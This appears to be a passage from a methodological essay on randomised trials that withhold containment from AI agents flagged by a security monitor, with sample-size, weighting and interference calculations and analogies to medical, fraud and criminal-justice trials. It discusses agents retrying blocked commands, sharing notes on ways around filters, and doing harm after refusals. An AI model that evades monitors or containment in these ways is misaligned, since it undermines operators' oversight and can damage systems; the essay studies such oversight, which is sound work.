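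|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | No | 0.10 | 0.62 | Block | Block |
| 91 | No | 0.10 | 0.03 | Block | None |
| 88 | Yes | 0 | None | Block | Block |

Episodes that seem too dangerous to leave uncontained have to be excluded before the random draw. If a security engineer looks at the withheld episodes after the draw and contains the dangerous-looking ones, the withheld group loses its worst cases and containment looks more harmful than it is. Designers of health trials also exclude cases before randomising. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health, gives the example of a phone app that sends prompts to people trying to stop smoking. The app never sends a prompt while the person is driving, and randomises whether to send one only at other times.

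When the response is suppressed, the command should run and the agent should receive its ordinary output, without a warning or an unusual delay. The software should also not open a security ticket, colour the episode red on a dashboard or add it to the user's list of recent denials. The people responsible for stopping the trial in an emergency need access to the assignments, but the graders do not.

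Before the trial begins, the operator should check that the random draw changes whether a flagged agent is contained. Wu found that the setting meant to turn on enforcement would never have reached the observer, which would have stayed in shadow mode. After Wu repaired this, verdicts now affected the quality scores according to the first day's reports, but a second fault prevented them from doing so. A similar fault in a withholding trial could leave both groups contained, and the operator would conclude that containment has no effect. Sending both branches a harmless test command that always triggers a flag would expose the problem.

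### Which part to withhold

The operator can withhold one part of containment at a time, and each choice answers a different question.

- Withholding the block lets the flagged command run. This is the only choice that shows what an agent does after its command really succeeds, and the only one that allows the flagged action to do damage.
- Withholding the explanation leaves the command blocked but gives the agent a bare denial. It tests whether the wording matters, as it seemed to in Sankar and colleagues' customer-service experiment.
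- Withholding the later restriction blocks the flagged command but leaves the agent's other access unchanged. For example, an agent that tried to upload a private file would fail, but it would keep its network connection. The operator could then see whether losing the connection leads agents to look for ways around the restriction.
- Withholding closer watching keeps the block and any restriction but assigns no live reviewer. With equal grading of both groups, it tests whether agents respond to being watched.

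It makes sense to withhold only the explanation at first, since a bare denial still stops the command. If agents later misbehave just as much with the full explanation as without it, the operator learns only that the wording makes little difference. Both versions might provoke agents equally, and a comparison that blocks every command could not detect this.

### Equal or score-dependent probabilities

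The simplest trial withholds containment with the same probability for every eligible flag. Stripe refined its method by making the probability fall as the score rises. A payment just above the threshold of 50 might have a fairly good chance of going through, while a payment scoring 100 might have a chance of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Manapat compares this to a risk team letting the company lose $10,000 a month to fraud for evaluation. Most of that money should go on payments the model is unsure about.

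Score-dependent probabilities also suit containment, because they allow fewer of the most suspicious agents to proceed. However, the withheld group will contain a larger share of low-scoring episodes than the contained group, so the operator has to use the recorded probabilities to correct for the difference before comparing rates. The estimates can also become unstable, because an episode withheld with a probability of one in 10,000 has to represent 10,000 similar ones. Stripe's accuracy figures jumped whenever a payment with such a low probability entered or left the 90-day period under analysis.

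However small the probability, overlap requires it to stay above zero for every kind of episode in the trial.

### One draw per episode or a fresh draw at each flag

An agent may trigger several flags in one episode. The operator can randomize once, at the first flag, and keep that assignment for the rest of the episode, or randomize again at each flag.

Health researchers call the second design a micro-randomised trial. In the smoking example, the app asks people several times about their urge to smoke. After each answer, it sends a prompt with probability 0.5, and the researchers record whether the person smokes in the next three hours. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a 2025 review, notes that such trials can show how an effect changes over time and between situations. These trials suit effects that appear quickly. For outcomes that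 are months away, *MCMTC* describes a different design with far fewer random draws.

Randomly deciding at each flag whether to withhold the block would measure how one block affects an AI agent's next few actions. But this design has a serious drawback if agents repeat blocked commands. With a 10% chance of withholding at each attempt, an agent that tries the same command ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The trial would reward retrying, and the agent might reasonably conclude that a denial is a temporary fault.

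Manapat recommends making a single decision for the whole payment session, so that every attempt goes through or none does. For agents, the equivalent is one random draw per episode. This measures the effect of containing an agent consistently from its first flag onwards, which is closer to what an operator's policy does. It also increases exposure, because an agent in the withheld group can take several flagged actions without being blocked. An operator can limit this by always containing an agent after a severe flag, in both groups, even when the flag comes later in a withheld episode.

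### When one agent's containment affects another

Randomizing each episode separately works only if containing an agent in one episode doesn't change what happens in another. Agents that share memory can easily break this condition. If a contained agent records a way around the filter in shared notes, an agent in the withheld group may read them and use the same method, even though nobody has ever blocked that agent.

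This interference can hide part of a real effect. If containment raises later misbehaviour from 10% to 20%, but half of the agents in the withheld group read such notes and behave like contained ones, misbehaviour in that group rises to 15%. The estimated effect then falls from 10 percentage points to 5. Messages between agents could cause the same problem.

The operator then has to randomise larger units, so that agents in different groups can't influence one another:

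- A user, if the agent keeps notes about that user between sessions.
- A group of agents, if they share files, messages or a task. All of them receive the same assignment.
- A time period, if every agent in the deployment is connected. The operator contains flagged episodes on some days and withholds containment on others, in a random order.

Switching between log-only and enforcing on randomly chosen days is much better than running one log-only month followed by one enforcing month, because an update to the agent is unlikely to coincide with every switch. Notes from a contained day can still influence the next day, so the operator should clear the shared memory at each switch or leave a gap before measuring again. Larger units also provide less information, so the operator may learn little more from a thousand episodes across 20 groups of agents than from 20 independent observations. Withholding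 containment from a whole group also leaves several suspected agents unconstrained at the same time.

Retraining lets one episode affect another even if the agents never communicate. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) studies A/B tests of recommendation systems, in which companies randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product. If the company keeps training its model on data from both groups, the resulting model differs from one trained on either group alone. Both groups then use this model, so the test no longer shows how either version would perform if everyone used it.

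A containment trial has the same problem if the developer retrains the agent or the monitor on the trial's records, because training on contained episodes would also affect the withheld group. The operator can keep both models fixed until the trial ends or train a separate copy of each for each group. Keeping them fixed is simpler, but it limits how long a trial can reasonably last when developers release new versions every few weeks.

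### Staff who know about the trial

Engineers who learn that some flagged agents are running without containment may start checking every agent more often, or stop giving agents access to important systems. If they don't know which episodes are in the withheld group, these precautions needn't favour either group. But the trial then takes place under unusually careful supervision, and its result may not apply once the staff relax.

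The trial can also change how staff work without their knowing. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding whether to release people before trial saw a computer's risk score only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu argue that somebody who sees a score in half of their cases may pay it less attention than somebody who always sees one, because people like to decide consistently.

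In their simplest model, the chance that a judge follows the score is b + as, where s is the share of cases with a score, b is the judge's basic willingness to follow it and a is the extra willingness that comes with constant use. If ρ is the average difference between the score's recommendation and the judge's own decision, then:

effect when half the cases have a score = ρ(b + a/2)

effect when all cases have a score = ρ(b + a)

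With b = 0.4, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, these effects are 18 and 24 percentage points. A trial that splits one judge's cases equally would therefore understate the effect of giving that judge a score every time. The bias reverses if judges have limited time and ignore more warnings as the number grows, because each warning has more influence when a trial shows them fewer. Raji and Liu simulated these possibilities based on the Wisconsin data, rather than observing them in judges' behaviour.

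The second possibility is especially relevant if a person reviews each contained agent. Withholding containment from half of the flagged episodes halves the reviewers' work, so they may examine the remaining agents more carefully. Withholding it from 5% would hardly change their workload. Automatic blocks avoid most of this problem because no reviewer has to decide whether to act.

If reviewers' habits affect the results, the operator can randomise by reviewer, so that each works under a single policy throughout. The operator should also tell staff that a trial is running and how to stop it, but not how individual episodes were assigned.

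### What the result would not predict

A withholding trial estimates the effect of being contained under the current policy, where almost every flag leads to containment. It doesn't show what would happen if agents learned that containment was rare.

The trial includes only agents that have already triggered a flag, so it cannot show whether the prospect of a block discourages agents from taking the first dangerous step. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of every 100,000 episodes, and misbehaviour follows 12% of the flags in the contained group and 9% in the withheld group. Containment then appears to provoke some agents, and abolishing it would reduce repeat offences from 120 to 90 if the number of flags stayed the same. But if the prospect of a block had been deterring agents, and flags doubled to 2,000 after containment ended, there would be 180 repeat offences at the same 9% rate.

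An agent with no memory of earlier sessions can't learn from experience that a policy has changed. It could still learn about it from documentation, notes left by other agents, or training on later records. Users and attackers could also learn about it and give agents riskier instructions.

An operator could study part of this effect by varying the share of flags that lead to containment. Economists have studied employment programmes this way, randomly choosing whether a small or large share of job seekers in each local labour market gets help, because helping one person can affect another's chances. An operator could likewise withhold containment from 5% of flagged episodes in some isolated groups of agents and from 50% in others, then compare how often agents in each group trigger a first flag.

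Varying the share of cases that receive an intervention reveals effects that an ordinary trial can miss. In the Wisconsin experiment, the original researchers found no significant evidence that one case influenced another. Raji and Liu point out that the researchers' test changed the order of the cases but kept the share with a score the same, so it could not have detected an effect of that share. Even if an operator varied the share, the trial would show only how agents respond while it runs. A model trained for months on records in which containment was rare might behave differently.

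## Choosing the number withheld and analysing the result

In an invented trial, a company's monitor flags about 600 coding sessions a month, which gives 3,000 eligible episodes over five months. The software randomly withholds containment from 600 of them and contains the other 2,400. Graders who don't know which episodes were contained find later misbehaviour in 48 of the uncontained episodes (8%) and 288 of the contained ones (12%).

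The difference is 4 percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance even if containment had no effect, because another random draw would have put different episodes in each group. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 600 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0129, or 1.29 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. Over many trials, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would include the true difference.

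This is good evidence that containment increased misbehaviour after the flag. The best estimate is that containment caused misbehaviour in 96 of the 2,400 contained episodes (4%), with an interval of about 35 to 157. The analyst can't tell which of the 288 episodes those were, or whether the agents were retrying blocked commands or working for longer. The result also doesn't settle whether to stop containing agents, because the flagged actions went ahead in 600 episodes and any harm they did must be counted separately.

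### How many episodes to withhold

Before the trial, the operator has to decide how small an effect it should be able to detect. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. If the true difference is the one planned for, the trial has an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes zero. The number of withheld episodes this requires is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k] / (p₁ − p₀)²

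Here p₀ and p₁ are the expected rates of misbehaviour in the withheld and contained groups, and k is the number of contained episodes for each withheld one. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With expected rates of 8% and 12%, the formula gives these group sizes:

| Contained episodes per withheld episode | Withheld | Contained | Total |
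|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 880 | 1,760 |
| 4 | 490 | 1,960 | 2,450 |
| 9 | 420 | 3,770 | 4,190 |

Equal groups need the fewest episodes in total, but withholding containment from one episode for every four contained leaves 390 fewer suspected agents uncontained. The trial takes longer, which matters little if the operator would have contained the extra episodes anyway. A ratio of one to nine reduces the number uncontained by only another 70 or so. Even with an unlimited number of contained episodes, the operator would have to withhold containment from about 360, because results in the withheld group would still vary by chance.

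Log-only monitoring can provide an estimate of the misbehaviour rate without containment. The operator must then judge how small a difference the trial should be able to detect, and a sensible choice is the smallest one that would change its policy. Smaller differences take more episodes to detect. If containment raised misbehaviour from 8% to only 10%, a one-to-four trial would need about 1,890 withheld episodes instead of 490.

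Planning assumptions are often wrong. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, quotes a hip study whose planners expected scores to have a standard deviation of 14 points. Interim data showed 18, so the trial's monitoring committee approved an increase from 120 to 214 participants. An operator can make a similar check partway through by looking at the overall rate of misbehaviour without comparing the groups.

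Severe outcomes are much harder to study. Suppose containment doubles the share of episodes in which an agent destroys important data, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Detecting that difference would take about 23,500 episodes in each of two equal groups. At 600 flags a month, the trial would take six and a half years, by which time the operator would have replaced the agent many times. A trial of practical size can therefore measure fairly common misbehaviour, such as repeated attempts at a blocked action, but not rare, severe outcomes.

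### When no severe event occurs

Having no severe events in the 600 withheld episodes would not show that withholding is safe, because the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200. This figure comes from the rule of three, which medical researchers use: if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, or 0.5% for 600 episodes.

The rule gives the highest true rate at which a run without events is still plausible. If each episode has probability p of a severe event, the chance of none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99%, for example, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit for 600 episodes rises to about 0.8%.

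*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 600 episodes had high scores, the limit for those episodes would be 6%, which is not very reassuring.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Here, if reviewers would find only 60% of severe events, the limit rises from 0.5% to about 0.8% (0.5 / 0.6). A short observation period could also miss harm, since an agent might leave behind a faulty script that does no damage until the following month.

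An upper limit also provides no comparison with contained episodes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But it expected about 16 such problems from other causes, so it added a comparison group of similar size that did not receive the drug.

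### An optimal size for a different purpose

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who developed holdout sets for updating medical risk scores, worked out how large a holdout set should be. In a population of N people, of whom n are in the holdout set, the total expected cost is:

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

The average cost for a person in the holdout set, who receives ordinary care without a score, is k₁. The average cost for everyone else is k₂(n), which depends on the size of the holdout set, n, because their score was trained on that set. With a larger set, more people go without a score, but the rest get a better one.

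The researchers prove that there is a single best size under four conditions:

- The cost per person in the holdout set doesn't depend on how many people are in it.
- More training data always makes the score more useful.
- Each additional person improves it by less than the previous one did.
- A well-trained score leads to better results than ordinary care, and a badly trained one to worse results.

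An operator could use the formula to decide how many episodes to run without acting on the monitor, in order to retrain it on the results. In an invented example, harmful incidents occur in 10% of episodes when nobody acts on the monitor and in a share 0.05 + 5/n when the operator does, where n is the number of episodes used for training. Across N episodes, the total number of incidents is lowest when n = √(5N / (0.10 − 0.05)) = 10√N. The best holdout set is 2,000 episodes (5%) when N is 40,000 and 4,000 (2.5%) when N is 160,000. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find the same square-root growth whenever the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n.

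With 40,000 episodes, the operator should expect 2,195 incidents at the best size, 2,245 if the holdout set is 1,000 too small and 2,212 if it is 1,000 too large. It is therefore better to err on the large side, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise. For their pre-eclampsia score, they estimated a best size of 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies over five years (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, with weaker assumptions about how the score improves, gave 13,313. The expected totals for the two sizes were 8,172 and 8,164 cases, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve.

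They acknowledge that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. In the formula, k₁ is then infinite, so no holdout set is acceptable. In containment, the equivalent is a flag too severe to include in the random draw.

An operator who wants to measure the effect of containment can't take the sample size from this formula. A larger holdout set trains a better score, whereas a larger withheld group narrows the interval around the difference in misbehaviour rates between the two groups. The width of that interval depends on the group sizes and the rates themselves, and hardly at all on how many episodes the company will run later. With 600 episodes withheld and 2,400 contained, the interval is about 5 percentage points wide whether the company expects 10,000 more flags or a million.

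A trial designed to measure an effect can also help improve the monitor. The withheld group shows how well the monitor predicts misbehaviour when nobody responds, but it contains only a fifth of the episodes. Chen and colleagues also use the treated cases, weighting each by its estimated chance of having the outcome without treatment and combining this with a second estimate that corrects for the treatment's effect. In their tests, this method identified the best of several prediction models more reliably than using the untreated cases alone. Averaging the monitor's measured accuracy in the two groups can favour the wrong model.

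### When the aim is to choose a policy

An operator may care less about proving an effect than about deciding whether to contain future episodes. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, studied this kind of choice in marketing, where a company tries two versions of a web page on some customers and then gives everybody else the better one. The total number of customers matters again, because those in the test bear its cost and the rest benefit. If neither version looks better beforehand, the best size for each group is:

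n = √( (N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)² ) − ¾(s/σ)²

In the formula, N is the number of customers, s is the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and σ is how much the average result is likely to vary from one version to another. In an example based on 2,101 earlier website tests, the formula gave 2,284 visitors per group out of 100,000, whereas a conventional test would have needed 18,468. The smaller test would choose the worse page 10% of the time, but mostly when the two pages were nearly equal and the mistake made little difference.

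Suppose an operator deciding whether to contain flagged agents expects 10,000 flags before the next version of the agent. Misbehaviour follows about 10% of flags, so s is 0.3, and the operator assumes σ is 3 percentage points. The best size is then about 430 episodes per group, roughly half the 880 needed for a conventional test, and the operator would choose the worse policy about 14% of the time. The outcome measure would also have to include damage from flagged actions that go ahead, because the formula leaves out any harm not included in that measure.

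Feit and Berman also show that unequal groups make sense when past evidence favours one treatment. Thirty earlier tests by a retailer suggested that customers who received its catalogue usually spent more. For a mailing list of 100,000, the best test withheld the catalogue from 588 customers and sent it to 1,884, compared with 7,822 and 15,996 in a conventional test. An operator with good reason to expect containment to help can justify a small withheld group in the same way.

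This approach suits a private decision better than a public claim. Under Feit and Berman's rule, a retailer chooses the version with the better expected result, however small its lead, and loses nothing if the versions are really equal. But if a company used the same kind of evidence to announce that containment provokes agents, other companies could weaken their safeguards for no reason.

### Correcting for unequal probabilities

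If the probability of withholding varies with the monitor's score, the raw rates can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the operator withholds containment from 30% of 2,000 lower-scoring flagged episodes and 5% of 1,000 higher-scoring ones. Misbehaviour follows in 5% of the lower-scoring episodes and 20% of the higher-scoring ones, whether or not the operator contains them. The raw misbehaviour rate is then about 11% with containment and 6% without it, which makes containment appear to cause misbehaviour.

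| Episodes | Withheld | Of which misbehaved | Contained | Of which misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 600 | 30 | 1,400 | 70 |
| Higher scores | 50 | 10 | 950 | 190 |
| All | 650 | 40 (6.2%) | 2,350 | 260 (11.1%) |

Containment appears to add almost 5 points because the contained group has a much larger share of high-scoring episodes.

Weighting each episode by the inverse of its probability of ending up in its group removes the false effect. Manapat explains the idea with a fair coin. If somebody reports 10 heads, the best guess is that they tossed it 20 times. In the withheld group, each lower-scoring episode had a 30% chance of being there and so represents 1/0.3, or about 3.3, flagged episodes. Each higher-scoring one represents 1/0.05, or 20. The weighted number of misbehaving episodes is 30/0.3 + 10/0.05 = 300, which is 10% of 3,000. In the contained group, the probabilities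 are 0.7 and 0.95, and the weighted number is 70/0.7 + 190/0.95 = 300, again 10%.

Stripe needs weights only for the payments it lets through, but a containment trial observes outcomes in both groups, so both need weights. Weighting also requires overlap. As Chen and colleagues point out, it can't be used if a fixed threshold decides which agents are contained.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Only 50 withheld episodes represent the 1,000 higher-scoring ones, so one more case of misbehaviour among those 50 would raise the weighted rate by 0.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 4 points on either side of the estimate, compared with about 2.6 if the operator had withheld the same number of episodes with equal probability.

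The simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply to weighted rates. Manapat suggests bootstrapping, in which the analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

### When staff override the draw

Security staff may contain some episodes that the software assigned to the withheld group. The analyst should still count those episodes as withheld.

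Suppose containment has no effect, and misbehaviour follows in 60 of 600 withheld episodes and 240 of 2,400 contained ones, 10% in each group. Staff step in and contain the 60 withheld episodes that look most dangerous, of which 24 go wrong anyway. The analyst could then compare the groups in three ways:

| Method | Withheld | Contained |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every episode in its assigned group | 60 of 600 (10%) | 240 of 2,400 (10%) |
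| Move the 60 to the contained group | 36 of 540 (6.7%) | 264 of 2,460 (10.7%) |
| Leave the 60 out | 36 of 540 (6.7%) | 240 of 2,400 (10%) |

Only the first method gives the right answer. The other two remove high-risk episodes from the withheld group and make containment look harmful.

Comparing agents by assigned group measures the effect of the assignment, including cases where staff override it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls this the treatment policy strategy. If staff override many assignments, this comparison understates the effect of containment. For example, if containment adds 4 points and staff contain a tenth of the withheld group, the expected difference between the assigned groups is 3.6 points.

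The analyst can recover the 4 points by dividing 3.6 by 0.9, the difference between the two groups in the share of episodes contained. The study of deleted Facebook comments made the same adjustment. The result applies only to episodes that staff would have left alone, and it assumes that the draw affected agents only by determining whether they were contained. An operator should also report the unadjusted difference, because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

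### When the units are groups

If the operator randomises whole users, teams of agents or days to prevent interference, the calculation must allow for similarity within each unit. With m episodes in each unit, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correlation ρ measures how alike episodes in the same unit are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome.

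Suppose the 3,000 episodes came from 150 users with 20 episodes each, and the operator withheld containment from 30 of those users. If ρ is 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1.95 and the interval widens from 1.5–6.5 points to about 0.5–7.5. If ρ is 0.1, the interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 and no longer excludes zero. An analyst who treated the episodes as independent would report much stronger evidence than the trial produced. An operator planning such a trial should multiply the required number of episodes by the factor by which the variance grows.

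### Looking at the results early

An operator will want to check the withheld group for harm while the trial is running. It is also tempting to compare the groups every few weeks and stop once the interval excludes zero. This produces too many false findings, because each comparison is another chance for random variation to look like an effect. If containment does nothing, a single comparison at the 5% level wrongly finds an effect in 5% of trials. With five equally spaced comparisons, the figure is about 14%. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says 19%, which is the usual figure for ten.)

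The remedy is to fix the number of comparisons in advance and require stronger evidence from the early ones. One trial quoted in the guide planned comparisons after 1,000 and 2,000 patients, each at a significance level of 0.001, and a final one at 0.049. This kept the overall risk of a false finding at 5%.

In the invented trial, these levels would require a difference of about 7.4 percentage points after 1,000 episodes, 5.2 after 2,000 and 2.5 after all 3,000. A steady difference of 4 points would therefore not have stopped the trial early, but it would have counted as an effect at the end.

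If an agent causes serious damage after its intervention was withheld, the operator should end the trial without waiting for a significance test. Stopping early leaves a smaller sample and a wider confidence interval. Somebody outside the research team can review the harm reports so that safety checks don't become extra comparisons of the main outcome.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

An analyst who can choose the outcome measure after seeing the data could similarly find an effect by chance. Misbehaviour could be measured as whether the agent makes any later attempt, the number of attempts, attempts per action, distinct actions attempted, completed violations or severe violations. If those six measures were independent and containment had no effect, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁶). The real measures overlap, so the chance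 would be lower, but still above 5%.

According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a comparison of 102 medical trials with their original protocols found that researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome in 62% of the published reports. In a separate set of 48 Canadian trials, main outcomes differed from the protocol in 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes.

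The operator can prevent this by writing down a precise main outcome before the first random draw, such as "the share of episodes with at least one attempted violation in the 20 actions after the flag, as judged by blind graders". The plan should also state the sample size, the probabilities of withholding, the stopping rules, how overrides will be handled and any subgroups to compare.

Medical researchers make such commitments public. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for trial reports, they should state the name of the registry, the trial's number and registration date, and where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. A company that doesn't want attackers to know that some flagged agents are running without containment could give a dated copy of its commitments to an outside auditor and publish it when the trial ends.

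### Reading the result

The first four rows of this table show different invented results for the main outcome. The interval is for the contained rate minus the withheld rate, in percentage points.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| 8% of 600 withheld, 12% of 2,400 contained (1.5 to 6.5) | Containment increased later misbehaviour under this policy. |
| 12% of 600 withheld, 8% of 2,400 contained (−6.8 to −1.2) | Containment reduced later misbehaviour. |
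| 10% of 60 withheld, 10% of 240 contained (−8.5 to 8.5) | The trial was too small. Containment could have nearly doubled misbehaviour or nearly eliminated it. |
| 10% of 6,000 withheld, 10% of 24,000 contained (−0.8 to 0.8) | Any average effect is small, though opposite effects in different kinds of episode could cancel out. |
| More attempts in the contained group, fewer completed violations | Containment provoked attempts but stopped many of them from succeeding. |
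| More misbehaviour in the contained group's live records, but no difference after equal blind grading of full logs | The live records probably reflect a detection effect. |
| No severe events in either group | The trial puts an upper limit on the rate but can't show which policy is safer. |

The third and fourth rows have the same rates but support very different conclusions. An operator who wants to show that containment does not provoke agents should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, say 3 points. The result supports that conclusion only if the whole interval lies below 3. With 600 withheld episodes, 2,400 contained ones and a rate of 10% in both groups, the interval would run from −2.7 to 2.7 and just meet that standard. The interval already shows which effects remain possible, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns against explaining a null result by calculating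 the trial's power afterwards from its own data.

Checking whether containment provokes some agents and deters others takes many more episodes than estimating its overall effect. If half the episodes come from one model and half from another, the difference between the two models' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. In the invented trial that is about 2.6 points, so the effects would have to differ by about 5 points for the interval to exclude zero. To measure that difference as precisely as the overall effect, the operator would need to withhold containment from 2,400 of 12,000 flagged episodes.

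## What comparable randomised trials on people found

No published trial appears to have randomly withheld containment from flagged AI agents and measured their later misbehaviour. Two experiments from late 2026 come fairly close.

Sawarni and colleagues, who also sent hostile messages to a coding agent, randomised whether a second model reviewed an agent's actions. The agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, handled customers' requests for a simulated shop. Each action they proposed had an even chance of running immediately or going first to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Reviewing either look-ups or changes to records made GPT-5 nano more likely to complete its task. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups made almost no difference on average, though it helped when the agent was fetching account details. However, no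 monitor had flagged these actions, and the researchers measured task success, not later misbehaviour.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested real refusals of flagged commands, but they compared refusing all of them with refusing none. Their agents worked in a sandbox while a monitor scored each command for risk. An episode counted as harmful if a command ran and broke the sandbox's rules. They recorded 7,200 episodes in which every command ran, then tested two risk thresholds. The software refused any command that scored above the threshold and let the agent try again.

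| Share of episodes with harm | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every command runs | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Prediction if the episode ended at the first refusal | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Prediction if the refused commands vanished and nothing else changed | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Actual result with refusals | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The actual rates were above the predictions for episodes that end at the first refusal, so some agents did harm after being refused, though not necessarily because of the refusal. The third row is a better comparison because it estimates how much harm would have got past the monitor if refusals had no influence on later behaviour. The actual rates were 2 to 3 percentage points lower than this estimate, so there is no sign that refusals provoked extra violations that the monitor missed, and they may have prevented a few. But Zhao and colleagues made this prediction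 after seeing the results, and it leaves out attempts that the software refused. A refusal also uses up one of the agent's limited steps.

Trials that randomly spared flagged individuals the usual response are much easier to find in courts, probation offices and hospitals.

### Taking young offenders to court

Officials can send a young offender to a juvenile court or divert the case, which means releasing the young person or referring them to a service such as counselling. Some criminologists argue that going to court makes reoffending more likely. According to labelling theory, a young person whom a court treats as a delinquent may begin to think of themselves as one, and family and friends may treat them differently. The theory also holds that police may watch that person more closely and arrest them more often, even if they offend no more than before.

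*Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) pooled 29 trials with 7,304 participants, reported between 1973 and 2008. Most of the trials assigned young people to court or diversion at random, and a few used a method such as alternating between the two. Most of the original researchers were testing a diversion programme and used court as the control. The review reversed the comparison to estimate the effect of court.

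The table gives that effect in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more offending after court.

| Measure | Trials | Effect of court | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, first follow-up | 27 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| Share who reoffended, longest follow-up | 27 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Offences per person | 7 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Severity of offences | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
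| Offending that participants reported themselves | 5 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 |

These effects are small. If 40% of diverted young people reoffended, an effect of 0.15 would mean that about 47% of those sent to court did. All five averages are in the same direction, but three of the intervals include zero.

The first four measures come from official records, which would show more offending if police watched the court group more closely. Petrosino and colleagues respond that young people sent to court also reported more offending themselves, which police scrutiny can't explain. Self-reports are the right kind of check, but the evidence from them is thin. In one Australian trial, official records showed fewer reoffenders in the court group, while the participants' own reports tended towards more offending.

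Four of the five trials with self-reports found more offending after court. The fifth compared ordinary court with a "teen court" and found a large effect in the opposite direction. Its researchers assigned participants before asking them and their parents to take part, then dropped many of them. The reviewers considered this a serious flaw. The other four trials have a weighted average effect of about 0.27, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.43. That would be fairly strong support for a change in behaviour, but excluding the only contrary result after seeing it is not a neutral test.

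A second objection is that diversion in about half the trials included a service such as family counselling. In those trials, court appeared to increase reoffending by 0.16, compared with only 0.04 in trials where officials simply released the young people. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but the gap suggests that part of the overall effect came from counselling reducing reoffending, not from court increasing it. Petrosino and colleagues reply that release did no worse than court and costs less. That is a good argument for releasing more young offenders, but it doesn't establish that court provokes offending. An AI agent in a withheld group gets no counselling, so the trials of simple release are the closer comparison.

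Researchers at Michigan State University, who had helped develop one of the diversion programmes, ran 12 of the trials and found an average effect of 0.20. The other trials averaged 0.03. Published trials gave larger effects than unpublished ones (0.18 and 0.06), although the review's conclusion mistakenly reports the reverse.

Court may also affect different people in opposite ways. In the eight trials where most participants already had a record, court increased reoffending by 0.29. In the three trials limited to first-time offenders, it reduced reoffending by 0.31, though the interval ran from a reduction of 0.73 to an increase of 0.11. The reviewers treat these comparisons as exploratory because each category has so few trials. Overall, court probably led to somewhat more offending than diversion with support, but there's little evidence that it led to more offending than doing nothing.

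### Watching probationers more closely

People on probation serve their sentence in the community under an officer's supervision and must follow conditions such as keeping a curfew, avoiding alcohol or attending treatment. Breaking a condition is a technical violation, which can send someone to prison even though it isn't a crime. Intensive supervision means more meetings, more drug tests and stricter enforcement, so it resembles containment that both restricts an AI agent and watches it more closely.

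*Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) covers 14 programmes in nine American states that randomly assigned about 2,000 adults to intensive supervision or to whatever they would otherwise have received. Most participants had long criminal records, but none had a current conviction for a violent crime. Those under intensive supervision met their officers an average of 5.8 times a month, compared with 1.6 times for those under ordinary supervision.

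The published averages for intensive and ordinary supervision aren't comparable, because the first covers all 14 sites and the second only eight. At the other six, the control groups were in prison or under another intensive programme. The right-hand columns below give simple averages for the eight sites that had both intensive and ordinary supervision.

| Within one year | Intensive, 14 sites | Ordinary, 8 sites | Intensive, same 8 sites | Ordinary, same 8 sites |
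|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | 37% | 33% | 36% | 29% |
| Any technical violation | 65% | 38% | 61% | 43% |
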